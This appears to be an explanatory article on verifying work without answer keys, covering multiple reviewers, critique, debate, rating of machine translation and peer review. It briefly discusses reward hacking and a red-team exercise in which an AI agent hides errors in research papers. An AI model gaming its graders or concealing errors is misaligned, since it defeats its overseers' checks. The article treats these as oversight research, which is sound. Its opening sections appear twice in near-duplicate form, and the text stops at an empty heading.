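# Verifying work without ground-truth tests: multiple reviewers, adversarial critique, red teams and debate

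## What it means to check work without a test

Some work can be checked with a test. Anyone can check a program that sorts numbers by feeding it a thousand lists and counting how many it sorts incorrectly. The tester doesn't need to understand the program, and two testers who use the same lists get the same result. A translated poem has no such test. If one reader who knows both languages finds that a line has lost its irony and another disagrees, no procedure outside their judgement can settle who is right. Much the same is true of a memo advising a city to charge drivers for entering its centre.

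The correctly ordered list is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the tester can know without relying on anyone's opinion of the program. Test-based verification means checking work by a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as running code, matching an answer key or having a computer check every step of a formal proof. Where no such procedure exists, reviewers, who may be people or AI models, examine the work and report its faults or rate it. Reviewers also make mistakes, and counting those mistakes seems to require the answer key that is missing.

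### From full tests to none

Most fields sit somewhere between the sorting program and the poem. The blog post *LLM verification* (2025) puts sudoku solutions, formalised proofs and code that must pass a specific test among the things that are cheap to verify, and puts proofs written in ordinary prose and the quality of academic papers among the costly ones. Mathematics and programming therefore appear on both sides. (Passing the tests is also not quite the same as doing what the user wanted.)

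Work can lack a usable test for different reasons. Sometimes checking it takes as much work as doing it. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) points out that really verifying a translated paragraph means translating it again. Sometimes the answer arrives too late. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. And sometimes competent people disagree about what a good answer would be, so even unlimited time and money would not produce an answer key.

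Policy analysis usually allows a partial test. A reader can redo a memo's arithmetic and look up its citations, but cannot look up whether its recommendation is right. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 237-page report that the consulting firm wrote for the Australian government's employment department, with references to papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he read that a law professor there had written a book he had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to a partial refund, but maintained that the findings and recommendations stood. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Checking the citations exposed the false references once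 somebody did it. Those references are a good reason to trust the analysis less, but neither they nor Deloitte's assurance shows whether its advice was right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the words "crisp" and "fuzzy" for the ends of this scale. A task is crisp when people can verify success and experts reliably agree. It is fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree.

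## What it means to check work without a test

Some work comes with a test. To check a program that sorts numbers, anyone can run it on a thousand lists and count how many outputs differ from the correctly ordered lists. The tester doesn't need to understand the program, and two testers who use the same lists get the same result. A translated poem has no such test. One reader who knows both languages may find that a line has lost its irony, another may disagree, and no procedure outside their judgement can settle who is right. The same is largely true of a memo advising a city to charge drivers for entering its centre.

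The correctly ordered list is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the tester can know without relying on anyone's opinion of the program. Test-based verification means checking work by a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as running code, matching an answer key or having a computer check every step of a formal proof. Where no such procedure exists, reviewers, who may be people or AI models, examine the work and report its faults or rate it. Reviewers make mistakes, and counting those mistakes seems to require the missing answer key.

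### From full tests to none

Most fields fall somewhere between the sorting program and the poem. The blog post *LLM verification* (2025) gives sudoku solutions, formalised proofs and code that must pass a specific test as examples of work that takes little effort to verify, and human-written proofs and the quality of academic papers as examples that take a lot. Mathematics therefore belongs in both groups. In practice, programming does too, because code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

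Work can lack a usable test for different reasons. Sometimes checking the work takes as much effort as doing it. According to *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), really verifying a translated paragraph means translating it again. Sometimes the answer arrives too late. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Sometimes competent people disagree about what a good answer would be, so even unlimited time and money would not produce an answer key.

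Policy analysis usually allows a partial test. A reader can redo a memo's arithmetic and look up its citations, but cannot look up whether its recommendation is right. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes a 237-page report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government's employment department. It cited papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he read that a law professor at his university had written a book he had never heard of. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to a partial refund, but maintained that the findings and recommendations stood. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The citation check worked once someone did it, and the false references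 are a good reason to trust the analysis less. But neither they nor Deloitte's assurance shows whether the advice was right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the ends of this scale "crisp" and "fuzzy". A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzziness from how well people judge the result. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the exact rule, yet people do it well. Problems arise on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues count many research tasks among them.

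### The basic procedures

In independent review, one or more reviewers read the work and report faults or rate it. They do not see each other's opinions before giving their own, because a second opinion adds little if the first one shaped it. Peer review at academic journals is a familiar example.

A panel combines several verdicts into one, for instance by majority vote. This helps when the members make unrelated mistakes, but much less when their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to get the same items wrong.

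Translators often rely on a second reader, who compares the draft with the original and corrects the draft rather than grading it. The second reader can also introduce new errors, which nobody will notice unless a third person checks the corrections.

In adversarial critique, a reviewer called a critic looks for errors in the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between AI models in which an answer counts as correct if no critic can prove a specific error in it. The critic must supply something small and checkable, such as a counterexample or a step that does not follow. An answer that passes may still contain errors that these critics missed.

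In red-teaming, a group or AI model called the red team attacks a plan, an analysis or a system to find out how it could fail. For example, Bowkis and colleagues propose that a red team get an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a defending team tries to find the errors.

In a debate, two sides argue before a judge, the person or AI model that gives the verdict. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not answer the question alone tell which side's argument fails. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. Real systems combine these procedures. In Marro and colleagues' contest, critic and answerer could debate for up to five turns each, a panel of other models then voted, and any case without a unanimous vote went to a human.

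### Detection rates, false alarms and where the numbers come from

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Neither is enough alone, because a reviewer can get a 100% detection rate by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

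A reviewer with decent detection and false-alarm rates can still raise mostly mistaken objections when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer flags 45 wrong claims and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the objections are mistaken. Studies of written criticism often report this share instead of the false-alarm rate, because a long essay has no fixed number of sound items to divide by.

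To calculate any of these, someone has to know which items are faulty. One solution is to plant the faults, known as seeded errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) used them to test an AI judge that grades financial spreadsheets. For each of 109 grading criteria, the researchers prepared a clean spreadsheet and one with a deliberate violation, and ran the judge on both three times. The judge missed the violation in 11 of 327 runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 327 runs on clean spreadsheets, for a detection rate of 96.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

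People did much worse on a harder task. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After three more rounds, in which they weighed verdicts and evidence from successively stronger AI agents, they reached 90.9%. But about four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so a reviewer who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored about 80% on a simple supported-or-not count.

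Seeded errors are limited to the kinds that somebody thought to plant. The spreadsheet violations were designed to be unambiguous. Huang and colleagues did better by modelling theirs on real failures of AI systems, but a check that catches every planted error may still miss a kind of error that no one has noticed yet.

Another approach is to wait and see whether a forecast comes true or other laboratories can repeat a finding. Later outcomes are often the closest an untestable field gets to ground truth. They are also slow and noisy, since good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. This kind of correction works well where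 hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields like psychology. It is no use where the first undetected error could be catastrophic, as Bowkis and colleagues worry it could be when judging whether an advanced AI is safe.

Researchers can also run a trial in a field where the answers are known, hide them from the judge, and check whether the procedure leads the judge to them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, or finished research whose results appeared after an AI model's training data ends. Marro and colleagues ran a mathematics contest that ranked eight models in roughly the same order as established mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. The ranking barely changed when GPT-3.5, a weak model, made the final decisions instead of humans.

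These trials give the clearest measurements, and most of the experimental evidence on debate and critique comes from them. But their weakness is the most serious of all, because results from testable fields may not carry over to untestable ones. A critic can point to the faulty step in a wrong proof, whereas a policy recommendation may be wrong only because someone misjudged how much weight to give one consideration against another. Marro and colleagues leave policy analysis as an open question for this reason. Another experiment can't settle the question directly, because measuring how well a procedure carries over to an untestable task would require grading that task.

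Indirect evidence is mixed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI models that score writing on pairs of texts matched for objective quality, so that they differed only in matters of taste. Standard scoring models picked the text that people preferred in 52.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Models that reasoned explicitly before scoring reached 81.8%. A test with objectively right answers might not have revealed this gap.

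### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The easiest measure to collect is agreement, which is how often two reviewers give the same verdict on the same items. It requires no known answers, but it measures consistency rather than correctness.

Raw agreement is misleading even as a measure of consistency, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, then

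κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Take two reviewers who each accept 80 of 100 items:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 66 | 14 |
| **A rejects** | 14 | 6 |

The two reviewers agree on 66 + 6 = 72 items, so p_o is 0.72. If each had accepted 80% of the items at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125, which means the reviewers achieved one eighth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

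In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI models labelled almost every answer in one category "false". Their percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which few answers deserved a "true". *Measuring agreement among several raters* discusses the "kappa paradox", in which very high chance agreement can make kappa low or even negative although the raters almost always agree. It makes sense to report both percentage agreement and kappa.

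Neither figure measures accuracy. In the table above, the reviewers disagree on 28 items, and if each item has one right verdict, exactly one reviewer is right on each of those. On the other 72, they could both be right every time or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anything from 14% to 86%. Disagreement limits how accurate the reviewers can be on average, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. If two reviewers check 50 sound items and 50 faulty ones, and both reject the same 5 faulty items and accept everything else, their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but their detection rate is 10%. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) warns that annotators can agree perfectly and share the same misconception.

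Unanimous answers can still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical exam question from one small AI model. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous votes were wrong. Eight samples from one model are about as far from independent reviewers as possible, though.

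Agreement between different models can be a better sign of accuracy than a model's consistency with itself. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested AI models on eye charts made up of the letter E turned in various directions. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, was 96% consistent with itself on charts where every letter faced the same way, but read only 43.0% of letters correctly overall. However, each model's agreement with the majority reading across all the models tracked its accuracy almost perfectly (r = 0.998). The majority reading was useful here because it was mostly right, which the researchers knew because they had the charts.

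A claim that an AI judge agrees with humans also means little unless we know which humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, though each panel's combined scores were reliable.

Low agreement is hard to interpret as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one mental-health expert gave 92% of AI replies on one topic a score of 2, while another spread the same replies over 3, 4 and 5. The researchers traced this to different professional views of what an AI must disclaim, which a vote would have hidden. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in news reports reached an agreement of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles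 any number of raters. Fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had flagged as false and the experts had passed. In 60% of these cases the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity, but scoring the judge against the experts would have counted every flag as a false alarm.

### Why this matters for AI

Developers improve AI models by rewarding good output, so they need a way to recognise it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified. For translations, arguments and policy advice, the reward has to come from the approval of people or AI judges. A model trained this way may learn to please the grader without doing better work, which is called reward hacking. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after such training to be mostly those that reviewers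 are least likely to catch. They also expect AI errors to look different from human ones, and future models to produce arguments that no human reviewer can follow.

Weaker reviewers may still be able to supervise stronger models if finding a fault stays easier than avoiding one. Marro and colleagues have some evidence that it does. Their eight models answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, but all did well as critics, with agreement rates of 88% to 96%. The questions were all mathematical, and another AI model, GPT-5.4, stood in for ground truth.

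## Translation: professional raters and second readers

The French sentence *La réunion est reportée à jeudi, car la directrice est malade* has no single correct English translation. "The meeting has been postponed until Thursday because the director is ill" would do for a notice. "The director is ill, so we're moving the meeting to Thursday" is better for a text message. The French also shows that the director is a woman, which both English versions leave out. Whether that matters depends on the reader. An answer key would have to list every acceptable version for every purpose, which nobody can do even for one sentence.

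People agree more easily on which translations are bad than on which are good. If a meeting will take place on Thursday, a translation that says it is cancelled would mislead any reader. Checking a translation therefore mostly means looking for faults, although it isn't always clear what counts as one. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) includes guidelines for raters, with the example of an English text that uses "gene-environment interaction" twice in quick succession. A Russian translation that drops the second mention has omitted something, but keeping it would make the Russian clumsy, so under the guidelines raters should not mark an error.

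### Revision, back-translation and team review

ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second reader. Translators first check their own drafts. The second reader, called the reviser, must also be qualified, and either corrects the errors or recommends corrections. A further reading by someone who looks only at the translation is optional. The standard doesn't require revisers to catch any particular share of errors, so an agency can comply fully and still employ revisers who miss many.

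Survey researchers have a harder problem, because they need the same question to mean the same thing in every language. If the Polish wording is slightly stronger than the Portuguese, a difference in translation will look like a difference in opinion. Their traditional check is back-translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the draft back into the source language, and the researchers compare the result with the original. The method is probably popular because researchers can make this comparison without knowing the target language.

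But back-translation misses some errors. Popov and colleagues' guidelines include a word-for-word Russian version of "We've all been there", which in Russian means that everyone was physically in some place. A literal back-translation would give "We've all been there" again, so comparing it with the original would reveal no error. A skilled back-translator may also unintentionally smooth over a clumsy draft, or make a new mistake that looks like a fault in the draft.

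In team review, two or more translators draft separate translations of a questionnaire, then go through them question by question with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, and the researchers test the questionnaire on a few respondents. The European Social Survey uses this approach, which requires several people who know both languages well but has them judge the translation directly instead of inferring its quality from another translation.

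Controlled comparisons are rare. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (Epstein, Osborne and colleagues, 2015) compared French versions of a questionnaire produced with and without back-translation and an expert committee. It concluded that the committee added value but back-translation did not. This result is suggestive at most, because the study covered one questionnaire in one language pair, and an expert committee resembles team review but is not identical to it.

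### Scoring a translation by its errors

Revision and team review improve a translation without measuring how good it is. Developers of translation software need to measure quality to decide which of several systems is best. The main public comparison is WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research teams submit systems and human raters evaluate the output. Two rating methods dominate there.

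The more detailed method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater sees the source text and the translation side by side and marks each stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span. For each span, the rater chooses a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity, major or minor. The rater doesn't give an overall score, which a formula calculates by adding up the weighted errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the standard weights as 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation.

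Suppose a system translates the French sentence as "The meeting on Thursday is cancelled, because the director finds herself ill." A rater might mark three errors:

| Span | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| on Thursday is cancelled | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| the comma before "because" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| finds herself ill | Awkward | Minor | 1 |

The score is 5 + 0.1 + 1 = 6.1, and lower is better. Another competent rater might count "on Thursday" and "is cancelled" as two separate major errors and give 11.1. A third might see nothing wrong with "finds herself ill" and give 5.1. All three noticed the error that matters, but the highest score is about twice the lowest.

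Raters also have to make arbitrary choices between categories. Popov and colleagues count 36 subcategories in the core version of MQM and about 200 in the full one, and some of them overlap.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories used in MQM. The rater marks major and minor errors, then scores the segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, from 0 to 100. On this scale, 33 means "some meaning preserved" and 66 means "most meaning preserved". These scores, not the number of marked errors, determine how systems rank. In earlier studies that Popov and colleagues cite, raters spent a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM.

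### A second pass over the ratings

If a second reader improves a translation, a second reader might also improve a rating. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this at Google with 18 professional translators who regularly do MQM work. The material was news text from WMT's 2023 competition, translated from Chinese into English by 16 systems and from English into German by 13. (One "system" in each set was a human translator.)

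Three people rated each document independently. One of them then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Raters also reviewed marks from two AI systems, one using GPT-4 and the other using a version of Google's Gemini trained on earlier MQM ratings. They could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing marks had come from. The table gives the results as percentages of the number of existing marks, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

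| | Own marks | Another person's marks | AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9 / 10.2 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
| Changed | 7.8 / 6.4 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 27.6 |
| Kept unchanged | 81.3 / 83.4 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 48.0 / 47.5 |
| Added | 30.1 / 41.0 | 59.2 / 54.6 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

Even raters rereading their own annotations marked three or four new errors for every ten they had marked the first time. When they reviewed someone else's annotations, they added between five and six. Additions outnumbered deletions in every column, so a professional working in a single pass more often misses errors than marks things that are fine. The very high figures for AI annotations are partly due to how few errors the AI systems had marked. People marked 2.7 times as many in their first pass.

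Finding more errors is an improvement only if they are real. Riley and colleagues had no answer key to check them against, so they measured agreement between separate raters. For each pair of translations of the same text, they checked whether two sets of ratings agreed on which translation was better, or that the two were equal. First-pass ratings agreed on about 53% of Chinese–English pairs and 57% of English–German pairs. When both sets had been through a second pass, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%. The overlap between the marked spans, where 1 is a perfect match, also rose from roughly 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese–English and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English–German.

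Part of the rise in overlap may be due to chance, because two people who mark more text are more likely to mark the same parts. Agreement about which translation is better seems less affected by this. That agreement doesn't show that the raters were accurate, but they weren't simply agreeing with themselves or copying each other, because no rater contributed to both of the sets being compared.

The researchers also tested whether second readers trust existing marks too much. They planted false errors in one document per language pair, choosing one or two words that none of the three original raters had objected to and labelling them a major error in a random category. Unlike the usual seeded errors, these were in the review rather than the work. Second readers left 12.8% of the false errors untouched in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected almost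 none. A few raters account for much of this. One English–German rater kept 78.8% of the false errors, while the median rater kept 13.5%. A few of the planted marks may have landed on real errors that everyone had missed, but that seems unlikely to explain a quarter of them.

Raters who start from AI marks run the same risk of trusting them too much, but starting from them seems to help on balance. Ratings that began from AI marks agreed better with the twice-checked human ratings than ordinary first-pass ratings did in every comparison but one, which was a tie. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. All the raters were experienced and both AI systems were reasonably good, so the results might differ with a weaker AI or a less confident reader.

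### Better-qualified raters with more time

Popov and colleagues, most of them at the Russian technology company Yandex, suspected that WMT's raters were working too fast to see subtle errors. They took 497 English segments from the 2024 competition, each with seven machine translations into Russian and one human translation, and had thirteen professional translators rate the translations again. The raters, chosen through tests and interviews, used a new method called Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation (RATE). It has fewer categories than MQM, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

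A second group used ordinary ESA, with some examples added to the guidelines. These in-house raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily any training in translation. The table compares both groups with the original WMT raters.

| | WMT raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per translated segment | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
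| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The professionals took about 11 times as long as the WMT raters and marked about 7 times as many errors. They marked about 8 times as many major errors, and only 0.33 of their 4.66 errors per segment were at the lowest level of severity, so stricter marking of trivial errors can't alone explain the difference.

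The middle column is the most informative because the in-house raters used nearly the same method as the WMT raters but marked five times as many errors. Most of the difference therefore comes from the people and the time they took. The in-house raters also found almost as many major errors as the professionals, and the additional errors the professionals found were mainly minor. It is impossible to say whether they found these because of their training, the new method or the extra four minutes, because all three changed together. Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people try every method.

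The professionals' ratings changed the results of the competition. Seven of the eight translations were statistically indistinguishable by the WMT raters' 0–100 scores on these segments, but the professionals' scores separated the eight into seven groups. The professionals also rated two of the machine systems above the human translator for accuracy (83.7 and 82.4 against 80.8) but the human above all the machines for fluency (87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine), a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

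Popov and colleagues report that the professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors the WMT raters had found, while the WMT raters' marks covered 21% of the professionals'. The 90% figure is inflated because any segment where the WMT raters marked nothing counts as fully covered. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Beyond Prompts* with a stricter count on 600 other English–Russian translations from WMT. They found that 61.9% of the WMT raters' marks matched an expert's mark, and that the WMT raters had found 12.3% of the errors the experts found.

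But the experts often disagreed with one another. A second expert marked only 46.8% of the errors that the first had marked. Raters without formal training in translation found more of the errors the experts had marked when they saw two translations of the same text together (39.3%) than when they saw one at a time (31.8%).

### How automatic metrics depend on human ratings

Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automatic metrics day to day. Older ones, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. They use one good translation as an answer key. If the reference is "The meeting has been postponed until Thursday because the director is ill", "The meeting has been cancelled on Thursday because the director is ill" will score very well. "The director is ill, so we're moving the meeting to Thursday" will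 score badly, although it is correct.

Newer metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are language models trained on past human ratings to predict the score a person would give. Since 2023 researchers have also used general-purpose AI models as raters, giving them the MQM or ESA guidelines and asking them to mark errors. These AI raters need no training on ratings, but researchers still validate them by comparing their ratings with people's. WMT's 2026 competition for automatic evaluation used human ratings as the "gold standard" (WMT, 2026).

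Disagreement between raters therefore limits how well their scores can be used to evaluate a metric. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent and equally large. Even a perfect metric, which gave every translation its true score, would then correlate with either rater at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

Since 0.71 is more than 0.5, a metric can agree with people better than they agree with each other. This may be because the metric is more accurate than a single rater, or because it has picked up habits the raters share, such as overlooking the same kinds of error. The agreement figures look the same in both cases. Averaging over several raters raises the highest agreement a metric can reach, but doesn't correct for shared habits.

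When hurried raters miss real errors, a metric that finds those errors will seem to be raising false alarms. This has probably happened, because on the RATE material an AI rater using GPT-4o found 44% of the errors that the professionals had marked, about twice the share that WMT's human raters found.

### Do AI raters now match people?

In some settings, an AI rater can find more of the translation errors that experts mark than another expert does. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues built a rater that collects reports from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Claude then merges into one. Three experts had annotated each of the 600 translations. The researchers compared the AI rater with two of them and used the third as the human baseline. The AI rater found 60.3% of the errors the two experts had marked, while the third expert found 46.8%. About the same share of each rater's marks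 were correct by the two experts' standard (45.8% for the AI and 44.3% for the third expert). F1, which combines the two measures, was 52.1 for the AI and 45.5 for the third expert.

The AI rater did less well at deciding which of two translations was better overall. It agreed with the experts' MQM scores on 69.3% of pairs, against 75.3% for the third expert. Some of that gap could be chance, since there were only 300 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 74.7%. Having a professional rate 10,000 segments once costs about $48,900, compared with about $1,700 for the three-model rater.

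A second reading by the same AI helped much less than a second opinion from a different one. When GPT-5.4 looked again for errors it had missed, the share it found of the errors the experts had marked rose from 51.5% to 58.4%, but the share of its own marks that were correct fell from 46.2% to 40.5%.

The researchers chose this design by comparing variants on English–Russian translations, so its results in other languages are a fairer test. On Chinese–English text with MQM ratings, it did better than a second human rater, with an F1 of 49.9 against 42.9. On English–Italian text with ESA ratings, it did worse, with 18.2 against 22.6. It found 70.1% of the errors that people had marked in the Italian text, but only 10.5% of its own marks matched one of theirs. Either most of the AI's marks were false alarms, or the ESA raters had again missed most of the errors. The second explanation deserves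 some weight, given what happened when professionals reviewed the Russian material, but only another careful human review could settle the question.

Almaghout and colleagues, at Apple, looked at many more languages and were more pessimistic. They tested four AI models on three sets of texts: WMT's 2023 and 2025 data, and a private collection of web pages covering 70 language pairs. The private collection matters because no model can have seen it in training. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.667 is the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the figures fell below that, for people as well as for AI. (Almaghout and colleagues allow that 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.)

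The 2025 data covered 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human raters significantly better than the raters agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20. Results varied by text type. On literary texts it was better in 4 of 12 language pairs and worse in 6, and on news it was better in 1 of 14 and worse in 6. An AI rater that has done well on one type of text therefore needs checking again before anyone relies on it for another.

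Some of the AI raters' good results are also less impressive than they look. On the private web pages, most of the models beat human agreement on translations between two languages other than English, where people agreed least. For Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human ratings barely agreed with each other, and Gemini agreed well with one and poorly with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was bad and suggest using AI raters to detect such cases.

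These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams tested different setups. Apple's team used older or smaller models with a single set of instructions, and turned off extended reasoning for two of them. The Yandex team used the strongest models it could get, gave them carefully chosen examples, and worked mainly in a language pair with plenty of training data. A good AI rater now seems to be about as useful as one expert for finding errors in a widely used language, but there is no comparable evidence for most other languages.

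Developers have an incentive to make stronger claims for their own AI raters. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared Tencent's AI rater with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation typically varied by 15.6 points out of 100, and the AI's by 3.3. But the AI's scores came from running one rater ten times, while the human scores came from ten different people, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is more accurate. A more relevant result is that the AI picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, and the average annotator 54.7%, judged against a standard that experts made by correcting the annotators' own scores. Three of the ten annotators beat the AI. Neither figure is far above guessing, which suggests that many of the translations were about equally good.

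### The 2026 competition

WMT's latest results, from October 2026, confirm that ranking systems is much easier than rating individual translations. In the official figures for eight priority language pairs, as reproduced by Tencent's team, the top entry was Gemini 3.6 Flash, working without a reference translation. On a measure of how well metrics rank whole systems, it scored 0.924, and chrF, which only counts shared characters, scored 0.890. For differences between individual translations of the same text, the correlation with human ratings was 0.736 for Gemini and 0.601 for chrF. A metric's errors on single segments largely cancel out over hundreds of segments, so a crude metric can be good enough for choosing a system but poor for deciding whether a particular document is ready to publish. The 2026 competition added a task closer to that decision, in which an automatic evaluator must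 judge whether a segment is free of errors.

AI raters need not be large to be competitive. The organisers' findings paper, which Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists in the conference programme, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

AI raters and trained metrics both tend to overrate fluent text in the wrong language. About 60% of the "Egyptian Arabic" translations in WMT's 2025 data were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human raters gave these translations zero, as the guidelines required. Almaghout and colleagues found that the AI models given the same guidelines still scored them highly because the meaning was right.

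Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) ran into the same problem while preparing reference translations for the 2026 competition, which had none written or corrected by people for ten language pairs. They had seven AI models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic metrics to choose the best version of each. A language detector then flagged 154 of the chosen versions as being in the wrong language. It was right about all but nine, which were Indonesian texts it had mistaken for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Comparing the versions didn't solve the problem, because several models sometimes made the same mistake and their agreement looked like confirmation. Penalizing versions in the wrong language eliminated these cases.

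The metrics were also poor at choosing among good translations. Kanojia and colleagues checked them on 1,409 paragraphs from 2025, using the translations that people had rated best. MetricX correlated with the human scores at 0.50, and the other two metrics at 0.07 and 0.17. The three metrics had agreed closely with each other over the full range of candidates, mostly because all of them could separate usable translations from broken ones. WMT's human raters later scored the chosen references alongside the competing systems. The references were as good as the best entries where the metrics had picked a version from one of the strongest AI models, but up to 17 points out of 100 worse where they had picked something else.

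## Peer review of research papers

A scientist who wants to publish a paper sends it to a journal. If the editor thinks it is worth reviewing, they ask two or more researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, to read it separately. Each reviewer writes a report that lists faults and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting the paper. The scientist fixes what they agree is wrong and disputes the rest, and the editor decides whether to publish. Large computer science conferences complete the same steps in a few months, with reviewers giving numerical scores and a senior researcher taking the editor's place. Philosophy journals also use peer review, although their reviewers usually have only the argument to check.

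Reviewers almost never repeat the work they review. Someone reviewing a drug trial can notice that the totals in a table don't add up, that the trial compared the wrong groups, or that the conclusion goes further than the data, but can't tell whether the nurses recorded blood pressures correctly. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines by how much of the relevant evidence is available to a reviewer at the time of review. They classed only completeness of reporting as fairly reliable to check, and technical correctness, methods, coverage of earlier literature, reproducibility and ethics as partly checkable. For novelty, importance, clarity and fit with the journal, they argue, there is no ground truth when the editor has to decide. There is also no fixed rule for turning these criteria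 into a recommendation, or several recommendations into a decision.

Journal editors want at least three things from reviewers. The verdict on a paper shouldn't depend on which reviewers were asked, and reviewers should find real errors and favour the papers that later prove good. Reviewers can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and measuring each takes a different kind of study.

### Two committees, the same papers

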